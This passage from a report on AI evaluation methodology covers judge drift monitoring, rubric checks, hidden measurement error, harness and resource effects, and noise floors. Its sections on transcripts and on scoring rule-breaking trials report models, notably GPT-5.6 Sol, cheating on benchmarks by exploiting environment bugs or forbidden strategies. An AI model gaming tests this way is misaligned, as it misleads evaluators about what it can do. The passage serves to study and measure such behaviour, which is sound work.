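For pass-or-fail grading, evaluators can use human labels to estimate the judge's two error rates. If a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of good answers, a model that truly fails 20% of tasks will appear to fail 24%, and one that truly fails 30% will appear to fail 31%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to seven. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rates and the true failure rate together, using a few human labels and many judge labels. A new judge needs new estimates because its error rates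 may differ.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

If a judge scores a product's answers every day and the average falls, the product may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. An anchor set can distinguish the two because its answers never change, so a lasting shift in their scores means the judge has changed.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, builds a monitoring method on this idea:

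1. Before monitoring begins, people score a fixed set of answers. Li used 200 anchors.
2. The judge scores the same anchors, and the evaluators record the average gap between its scores and the human scores. The gap doesn't need to be zero, because only a change in it matters.
3. During monitoring, the judge scores a sample of the product's new answers. After every five new answers, it also rescores one anchor chosen at random.
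4. The evaluators monitor two quantities. One is the judge's average score for new answers, by topic and criterion, which they estimate with the help of a cheaper judge that scores every answer. The other is the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchors.
5. A system alarm sounds when there is enough evidence that the scores for new answers have fallen. An anchor alarm sounds when there is enough evidence that the gap has changed in either direction.

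Evidence that the judge has become stricter builds up like winnings from a series of bets. The tally starts at 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by 1 + λ(q − g), where g is the new gap and q is the average gap at the start, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier scores. If λ were 1 and g were always 0.06 below q, the tally would grow by 6% with each anchor and pass 100 after 80 anchors, or 400 new answers.

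If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the tally ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the evaluators check it. Li ran ten tallies at once, one for each direction on each of five criteria, so the chance of any false anchor alarm was at most 10%.

A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, so the system alarm may sound first even though the product is fine. The evaluators therefore wait for a set number of further answers, called the guard window, before blaming the product. The decision rule has three outcomes:

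- **No change detected:** neither alarm sounds.
- **The judge changed:** the anchor alarm sounds, either without a system alarm or no later than the end of the guard window after one.
- **The system got worse:** the system alarm sounds, and the anchor alarm doesn't sound by the end of the guard window.

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change at item 300, and ran each test 60 times. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. No run misclassified it as a change in the product, but that error was easy to avoid here because the new judge was more lenient and the system alarm responds only to falling scores.

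Giving the same judge a stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores. With a guard window of 300 items, the method identified the changed judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. In half of these runs the product had also got worse, but Li's rule reports only the judge when both alarms sound within the window. After a report of a changed judge, evaluators need to restore or recalibrate the judge and then recheck the product.

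The method also needs enough anchors. Li tested it with an artificial change to the judge, using only 50 anchors and rescoring one after every 20 answers. In 48 of the 60 runs on chatbot answers where only the judge had changed, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product.

Li compared his method with what he describes as the usual practice, which is to run a z-test on the recent anchor gaps after every new anchor score. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but repeating it hundreds of times makes at least one false alarm much more likely. When nothing had changed, the repeated z-tests gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on chatbot answers and 67% on summaries, compared with 3% for Li's method on both.

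Evaluators who are only switching from one judge to another can have both judges score the same anchors, then compare the scores with one paired test. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while the fifth, a 19-point change, needed about 100. Evaluators should save the old judge's anchor scores in case they lose access to it, as Sunkavalli did with Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the audit.

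### Whether a judge follows a new rubric

A judge may not follow an edited rubric. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They took 1,000 conversations with answers from Gemma and Llama, and used another model to rewrite criteria to mean the opposite. The answers stayed the same, so a judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdicts.

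The expected reversal occurred for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. The judge failed 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of Llama's under both the original criterion and its opposite.

The researchers inspected the rewritten criteria by hand, but some of these double failures could still be correct, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither a criterion to recommend them nor one to advise against them.

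A second experiment kept the criterion fixed and compared an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it. The judge gave the expected pair of verdicts for only 37.7% of 493 pairs and reversed them for 17.8%. Errors in the generated answers could explain some of this, but the result makes it less likely that the rewritten criteria were the whole problem.

All of these verdicts came from one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a larger or newer model might do much better. But the results show that evaluators can't assume a judge applies a new rubric just because the prompt contains it. If scores barely change after a rubric edit, the new standard may make little difference to those outputs, or the judge may not be applying it.

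To check that the judge applies a revised rubric correctly, evaluators can write a few test answers for each criterion they changed. Some should pass only under the old version, some only under the new version, and some should get the same verdict under both. If the verdicts don't follow this pattern, the evaluators need to fix the judge or its prompt before they use the new rubric.

### Error that more tasks do not remove

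A version record shows which judge and prompt the evaluators used, but another reasonable choice might have produced a different score. The usual standard error doesn't include this variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes a broader measure, total evaluation error, which includes variation from tasks, prompts, judges and repeated calls, as well as interactions between them, such as a judge being unusually harsh on a particular task.

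In simplified form, the variance of the mean score is the task variance divided by the number of tasks, plus the prompt variance divided by the number of prompts, plus the judge variance divided by the number of judges. Adding tasks therefore reduces only the task term, and evaluators can reduce the other two only by averaging over more prompts and more judges.

For example, suppose that task scores have a standard deviation of 40 points and that the averages of equally suitable judges have a standard deviation of 3 points. Leaving out prompts and combinations, the standard errors in points are:

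| Number of tasks | Tasks only | Tasks and one judge | Tasks and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

With 10,000 tasks and one judge, the usual calculation gives a standard error of 0.4 points, but the full standard error is 3.0 points. The interval from the usual calculation is very narrow, but its centre depends on which judge the evaluators chose.

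Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With 2,000 matches, a 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average result across three judges and five prompts only 78% of the time. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

The safety data came from AILuminate, a benchmark published by MLCommons, which also funded Messing's work. Three judges assessed 141 responses from four models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and judges' disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much as the original would reduce the error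 by only another 5%.

Prompts can matter much more in other settings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with no judge, four suitable prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, but including a fifth and marking the cut-off responses to it wrong would have raised that share to 70%. The fifth prompt didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and Messing excluded it because many of the responses were cut off.

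These figures apply to one system's score. When the same judge scores two models, its general severity cancels out, but it may still favour one model's style. Messing's analysis doesn't separate this effect, so the 53% to 70% shortfall doesn't directly apply to a difference between models. Evaluators can check for this effect by calculating model A's lead over model B separately for each judge and prompt. If A leads by three points with one judge and trails by one with another, the claim that A is better depends on the judge.

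A claim about quality, rather than only about scores under one named grader, needs an extra margin of error for differences between judges. Averaging over several judges can make such a claim more precise. The version record should then list every judge on the panel, and replacing one changes the version.

### Changing a rubric

To measure the effect of a new rubric on saved outputs, evaluators can take these steps:

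1. Save the complete record of the old grader and give the new one a new version number. Change only the rubric if possible. If the judge must change too, score the outputs with all four combinations of rubric and judge, as METR did when it changed both its tasks and its software.
2. Use the test answers to check that the judge applies the changed criteria.
3. Select stored outputs from every model in the comparison, covering the full range of quality. Include ordinary outputs as well as specially written examples, which can exaggerate a change. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on their anchor set, but only 0.11 stricter on a wider sample, where the difference could have been chance.
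4. Score all of these outputs under both versions at about the same time. Score them a second time under the old version to see how much the results vary without any edit.
5. Compare the old and new scores separately for each model. In the earlier example with new point weights, A lost 0.6 points and B lost none. The average loss of 0.3 points would be the wrong adjustment for both.
6. Check whether individual outputs have changed order and whether the new scores still distinguish good work from bad.

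Zhang and Yang sort changes of judge into three types, each with its own remedy, and the same approach works for a change of rubric:

| Result of the comparison | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every model shifts by about the same amount and the outputs keep their order | Adjust the old scores and label the adjustment, or rescore them |
| The models shift by different amounts, or many outputs change order | Rescore the old outputs |
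| Most outputs now get the same score | Don't use the new version until the judge, prompt or scale is fixed |

When outputs change order, no conversion formula can recover the new scores from the old ones. In Zhang and Yang's data, a single formula could correct the average but explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. They suggest that about 200 judge calls are enough to identify the type of change, but they set their thresholds after seeing much of the data and have since tested them on only two more pairs of judges.

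If all the old outputs are available, rescoring them is the best choice because every score then comes from the same version of the rubric and grader. This is often affordable. Sunkavalli made about 110,000 short judge calls for around $460, though long agent transcripts would cost more. If some outputs are missing, evaluators should start a new series, mark the break on any chart, and publish both scores for the models they graded under both versions.

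People need to score the anchor set again under the new rubric. The old human scores reflect the old standard, so a judge that correctly applied the new one would appear to have drifted.

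## Checking the evaluation setup before trusting a score

Versioned tasks and a versioned grader make a score repeatable, but if the setup is faulty, evaluators will get the same wrong score every time. A machine with too little memory can stop a correct solution from running, and a lax test can pass a trial in which the model did nothing. Four checks catch many of these faults before the final runs. The first two don't need a model, so they are practical to run on every task.

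### A correct solution and an empty answer

Evaluators start by submitting a known correct solution to each task, using the same harness, machine and grader that the models will use. If the solution fails, something in the setup is wrong. A software package may be missing, the tests may check for something the task doesn't mention, or the time limit may be too short for the tests to finish. This check distinguishes broken tasks from tasks that are too hard for every model, since both appear as zeros in the scores. If 20 tasks in 500 are impossible to pass, no model can score above 96%, and the gap between two models usually shrinks.

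A solution known to be correct should pass a task's tests every time. If a test depends on an unreliable network connection, it might accept the same correct solution only nine times in ten. The resulting variation looks like prediction noise, even though the answer hasn't changed. Evaluators can catch this by running the solution several times while the machines are as busy as they will be in the final runs.

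Evaluators sometimes have to leave out tasks they can't get to work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model that passes 70% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, so a comparison needs to leave out the same tasks for both models.

The second check is to submit nothing, either a blank reply or an unchanged code repository. This should fail every task. If it passes one, that task's tests check too little. For example, if a task asks for a faster version of a program but the tests check only that the output is correct, the original slow program will pass. In the scores, both weak and strong models pass such tasks, and some of the passes come from trials that crashed early or produced almost no text. If 25 tasks in 500 accept an empty answer, a model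 with no ability scores 5%. Evaluators should also submit a wrong answer in the right format, because some graders reject a blank but accept almost anything else.

### Sorting the failures

For the next check, evaluators do a small run with the real models and look at every failed trial to decide whether the model got the task wrong or the harness prevented it from finishing. Harness errors include crashed containers (the isolated environments in which agents work), requests that the model's provider refused, and replies that were cut off. These errors often cluster in the same hour, on the same memory-intensive tasks or with the same provider.

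Harness errors make a model look weaker than it is. In the running example, suppose in 20 of B's 155 failures, the provider refused the request because too many had arrived at once. B then passed 345 of the 480 tasks it had a chance to attempt, or 71.9%, which is better than A's 71%.

Epoch AI ran several open models, which anyone can host, through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. It retried each failed request up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. Refused requests substantially lowered several providers' scores. Epoch used this rule only to compare providers, and it normally clears all errors before publishing a model's score.

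Evaluators should usually rerun trials that ended in a harness error. Leaving them out can bias the score, because crashes may be more common on the hardest tasks. Evaluators should decide whether to rerun a trial based only on the error log, and apply the same rule to both models. Otherwise, one model will get extra chances.

The number of unfinished trials can also change what a result means. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved a simulated company network, built by the UK AI Security Institute, in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, "solved every run it finished". The predecessor's result could be as good as GPT-6.2 Astra's or much worse, depending on how many runs didn't finish and why.

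### Reading transcripts

The last check is to read a sample of transcripts, which record what the model wrote, which tools it called and what the tools returned. Transcripts can reveal faults that produce no error message but make a score misleading. A model may score low because it misread an ambiguous instruction, or high because it found a way to pass without doing the task. In the blog post *Sol loves to cheat*, the developer jumploops (2026) describes scoring 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a home-made harness, then discovering that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had started to cheat.

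Transcripts can also explain a surprisingly low score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its researchers examined some of the attempts and saw the model dwell on each action while making little progress. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept working out the same game from the beginning.

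The sample should include randomly chosen passes and failures from both models. If a tenth of a model's passes involved a shortcut, a random sample of 30 passes would include at least one such case 96% of the time. If only one pass in a hundred did, the sample would include no such cases about three times in four. Evaluators should therefore also inspect suspicious results, such as a pass on a very hard task after only a few steps.

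### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0

A trial that runs out of memory is hard to classify, because the harness stopped it but an agent that used less memory might have finished. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends how much processing power and memory to give each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount and killed it as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory use could end a trial that was going well. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task. Anthropic's scores also didn't match the official leaderboard, whose system let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

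In February 2026, Anthropic reported running the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell at every step. The table shows both ends of the range and the 3x setting, where the pattern changed. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect.

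| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | About +2 points (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to about 3x, the extra headroom mainly reduced errors. The error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the success rate rose by less because most of the trials that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway.

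Beyond 3x, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every trial that no longer crashed had passed, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents using approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites, so the extra resources had made the test easier.

More memory helps some models more than others. One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which takes far less memory, so they have an advantage only when the limit is tight.

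Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. It ran 227 problems ten times each and raised the memory to as much as five times the baseline. Scores rose with memory, but by only 1.54 points in total.

Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and killing the container only at a higher limit. The limit should be high enough to absorb brief spikes but low enough that scores at the guaranteed amount and at the limit stay within noise of each other. A limit of three times the guaranteed amount met this standard on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but other benchmarks may need a different limit. The limit may still affect scores even when the difference is within noise. A gain of about 2 points with a p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of roughly 2.4 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about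 7.

Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard leads under 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. In its tests, moderate differences in resources moved scores by just under 2 points, on top of 1 to 2 points of ordinary sampling error. This caution would apply to A's two-point lead over B.

The 3-point figure is a rough guide based mostly on Anthropic's tests of its own models on one benchmark. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models but varied in size, and Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models. A lead of more than 3 points may still come from the setup, since scores at the extreme settings differed by 6 points. A smaller lead can be real if the setups match and there are enough trials.

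Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured the effect. Evaluators can guard against this by alternating the two models' trials and spreading them over several days.

### When equal settings treat models unequally

Even identical settings can favour one model, because a limit that stops one may never affect the other.

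Time limits favour fast models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations in which Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A one-hour limit would probably stop many more of Sol's trials than Astra's and widen the gap. The wider gap would be a fair measure of what each model can do in an hour, but a misleading measure of what each can do at all. A time limit also penalises a model whose provider is slow. If one provider generates text half as fast as another, its model gets half as many tokens in an hour.

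Token caps favour models that reason briefly. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper evaluation on GPQA-Diamond, and that some providers set lower limits. A model that answers in 5,000 tokens would be unaffected by the same cap. Some providers also cut off replies before they reach the advertised limit, so the evaluator's settings may not show the real cap. Evaluators should report how many of each model's trials reached the time or token limit.

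Another source of unequal treatment is the adapter, the software that translates the harness's requests into a form the provider accepts. Many providers accept a common format called Chat Completions, but it may not support all of a model's features. Epoch cites a report by the developer MiniMax that using its own interface changed scores by 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface.

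An adapter can also lose a setting without producing an error. Epoch sent requests for gpt-oss to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. Bedrock didn't receive the correct reasoning effort setting, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help.

Answer parsing can penalise a model for how it phrases its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the harness typically searches the reply for a letter in an expected pattern. Some versions of the prompt include an instruction to end with "Answer:" and the letter, while another includes only an instruction to think step by step. If the parser looks for "Answer: B", a model that ends with "so B is correct" gets no credit. The model that follows the format less reliably loses more points, so evaluators should count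 the replies from each model that the parser couldn't read, and read them.

A parsing fault may not show up in the total score. Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, chance could explain that whole range, so a fault that lowered a model's score by three or four points would be easy to miss.

The agent harness can affect a score even more than most of these settings. Epoch reports that changing the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

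### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

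| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Total cost, Standard | Total cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

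The usual headline scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, but these differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The harness also changes how much reasoning effort seems to matter. Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI's launch post claimed that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the harness in that sentence. News coverage then compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. Astra still leads Sol by 55 points when both use the Standard harness, so 37 points of the reported 92-point gap come from changing the harness.

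Other comparisons may not hold under a different harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's testing, less than half of Astra's 62.7%. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, says Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the test conditions may differ from ARC Prize's. If the claim is correct, Astra is far ahead with a minimal harness, but the two models score about the same with more elaborate ones. Scores this close to 100% also leave almost no room to measure a better model's advantage.

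### A common harness or each model's best

ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal interface gives a consistent comparison across providers. The interface contains all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. A common harness also limits tuning. Epoch warns that customising the harness for each model risks optimising for the benchmark, in which case a higher score may reflect the engineers' work more than the model's ability.

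OpenAI objects that a common harness can withhold something a model needs, such as its earlier reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to use that reasoning and deploys them that way in its products, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions most users never encounter. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but any developer who uses its API can turn on both settings.

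Both arguments are sound, but they support different claims. A researcher who wants to know which model does better with the same tools and information needs to run the models in the same harness. A company choosing a coding assistant needs to test each model in the product it would buy. A lead in the second test comes from the model and harness together, so the company might lose it by moving the model to another product.

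Evaluators who want to make a claim about two models themselves can run both in at least two harnesses. If the same model leads in each, the claim is stronger. If different models lead in different harnesses, evaluators should report the harness along with the model. ARC Prize now plans to publish Standard and Provider Adapter scores side by side, with clear labels.

### Scoring trials that broke the rules

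Reading transcripts may show that a model passed some tasks by cheating. METR (2026) uses this word when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In June 2026 it detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model that it had evaluated in the same agent harness. It estimated the model's time horizon in three ways:

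| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the trial | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | |

Counting cheating as success makes the horizon more than 20 times as long as under the standard rule, far outside that rule's interval of 5 to 40 hours. The interval covers sampling error under a given scoring rule, so it doesn't include the effect of choosing the rule. Other choices in the analysis seem to matter much less. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised METR's horizons by 28% to 47%.

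The scoring rule also changes the ranking. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* points out that Sol is behind it if cheating counts as failure and far ahead if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates for Sol robust, and the highest is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR has since added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but these don't settle how to score cheating.

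All three treatments have problems. Counting cheating as success credits a model for work it didn't do. Counting it as failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Discarding the trials removes the most evidence from the tasks where cheating is most common. For Sol, this left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

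For claims about capability, the best default is METR's standard rule, which counts a trial as a failure if it passes by breaking the task's rules. Evaluators should define cheating before the final runs and search both models' transcripts equally thoroughly. Otherwise, one model can look more honest only because its transcripts were checked less carefully. The instructions should state clearly what the task forbids. METR believes prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often models cheat.

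Evaluators should then calculate the result under the other treatments. Suppose 15 of A's 355 passes involved cheating and none of B's 345 did. Counting those 15 as successes keeps A ahead by 2 points. Counting them as failures reduces A to 340 passes, or 68%, and puts B ahead by 1 point. Before the evaluators can rank the two models, they need to fix the tasks that allowed the cheating and rerun both models on them.

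## Measuring the noise floor

Once the setup works, evaluators can measure how much scores vary by chance. The noise floor is the largest difference that chance alone would commonly produce between two equally good systems, given the number of tasks, the number of trials per task and the method of analysis. At the usual 95% level, the floor is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, and two equally good systems differ by more than that only one time in 20. With 500 tasks, one trial each and a standard error of 2.0 points, the floor is about 4 points, twice A's lead over B.

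Researchers also use "noise floor" for other quantities. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) uses it for the standard deviation of pass@1 across three runs of the same agent. This report's noise floor is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, times as large, because it describes the difference between two single runs, which varies more than one score does. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two identical systems can differ by 4 points on the same tasks by chance.

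*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also measured the spread across setups by rewording prompts without changing their meaning. This spread was 11 to 58 times as large as the spread between reruns with the same prompt at temperature 0. Ai2's *Signal and Noise* defines noise as the standard deviation of scores across the last checkpoints saved during a model's training. This measure helps a developer choose between training methods, but it doesn't show how much a finished model's score would vary if the model were tested again.

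### Data variance and prediction variance

Suppose a system has probability pᵢ of passing task i. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, a single trial of that task has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The average of this over all tasks is the prediction variance. The data variance is the variance of the pᵢ themselves, which is large when some tasks are much harder than others. Wang combines them using a standard result, the law of total variance:

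total variance = data variance + prediction variance

For pass-or-fail tasks, where pᵢ is the model's chance of passing task i, the prediction variance is the average of pᵢ minus the average of pᵢ². The data variance is the average of pᵢ² minus p², where p is the mean score. The two add up to p(1 − p). The usual standard error over N tasks, √(p(1 − p)/N), therefore includes both kinds of noise, even though one trial per task isn't enough to separate them.

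Suppose model A has a 92% chance of passing each of 250 easier tasks and a 50% chance of passing each of 250 harder ones. Its mean is 71%. The data variance is 0.21², or 0.044, and the prediction variance is 0.162. They add up to 0.206, which equals 0.71 × 0.29. Over 500 tasks, the standard error is 0.9 points from the choice of tasks and 1.8 points from A's varying answers, or 2.0 points in total. Averaging K trials per task divides the prediction variance by K. Ten trials reduce the standard error from A's varying answers to 0.6 points and the total to 1.1, but the 0.9 points from the choice of tasks remain.

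### Why pairing helps

The variance of a paired difference is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to pass the same tasks. Suppose A passes the easier tasks 92% of the time and the harder ones 50% of the time, while B passes them 90% and 48% of the time. The true difference is then 2 points whichever tasks the benchmark contains. Pairing removes the variance due to shared task difficulty, and only the two models' prediction noise remains.

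With one trial per task, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.9 points to 2.6. With ten trials per task, pairing reduces it from 1.6 points to 0.8. Pairing and repetition work best together because each reduces noise that the other leaves.

Wang's rule of thumb is that a paired difference has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/N). He explains it by assuming that a system's success rates across tasks follow a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, so the system almost always passes some tasks and almost always fails others, with fewer in between. Under this assumption, data and prediction each contribute half of a system's total variance. If the same tasks are hard for A and B, pairing cancels the data variance. The prediction variances of the two systems remain, and they add up to one system's total variance.

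In the example with 92% and 50% tasks, prediction noise accounts for nearly 80% of the variance, so the standard error is 2.6 points instead of the 2.0 that the rule predicts. Real benchmarks usually fit the rule better, but Wang lists exceptions. When models score close to random guessing on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, their results are almost independent and the noise is larger. Two results on SWE-bench Verified also departed from the pattern because the system used a fixed filter to choose among its answers.

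Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show how much the analysis matters. They apply to models that pass about half of the problems. "Averaging" means taking enough answers to each problem to remove most of the prediction noise.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
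| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The last column gives the smallest observed difference that would count as significant. The true difference has to be larger, about 2.8 standard errors, for an evaluation to detect it 80% of the time.

The gain can be greater when the systems are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. It rose to 3.5 standard errors when each task's results were averaged over five consecutive training checkpoints.

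Repetition helps much less with a single model's score. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, 2026) found that on one code benchmark, unlimited repetition could narrow the interval around a model's own score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. This is compatible with Wang's results because data noise dominates a single score, but pairing cancels much of it when evaluators compare two models.

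### Identical runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured prediction noise in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested every combination of three open models, two agent harnesses and two temperature settings, running each ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This produced 60,000 trajectories, the full records of an agent's steps.

The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. For example, Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in one harness with no change to its settings. A developer who ran it once and got 22%, then changed the prompt and got 25%, would have no good evidence that the new prompt was better.

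The standard deviation is a better measure than these ranges, which tend to widen with more runs. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, which puts the noise floor for comparing two single runs at about 4 points. This estimate covers only prediction noise, since every run used the same tasks.

Wang's Beta model predicts a similar amount of noise. For DeepSWE-preview, which passed 31% of tasks in one harness and 34% in the other, it predicts a standard deviation of 1.5 points in each. The measured values were 1.0 and 1.5. The Beta model predicts less variation at very high scores, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points at a score of 95%.

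### Variation at temperature 0

Repeated runs can give different scores even at temperature 0, where a model is supposed to choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) every time. Bjarnason and colleagues saw Qwen3-32B's scores range from 19.8% to 25.2% at this setting. They report that the standard deviation didn't fall at temperature 0 for any model in either harness. Some values rose, but with ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases aren't strong evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less stable.

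The variation comes partly from rounding. Computers round long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware and with how a provider groups requests. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran the same model at temperature 0 on two machines and found that the outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens.

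One different token can change everything after it, because the model bases each new token on all the text so far. For an agent, a different phrase may lead to a different command, which returns different information and leads to a different plan. In one harness, two runs of DeepSWE-preview first differed at a median of token 5 with the recommended temperature and token 56 with temperature 0, which is still very early in the trajectory.

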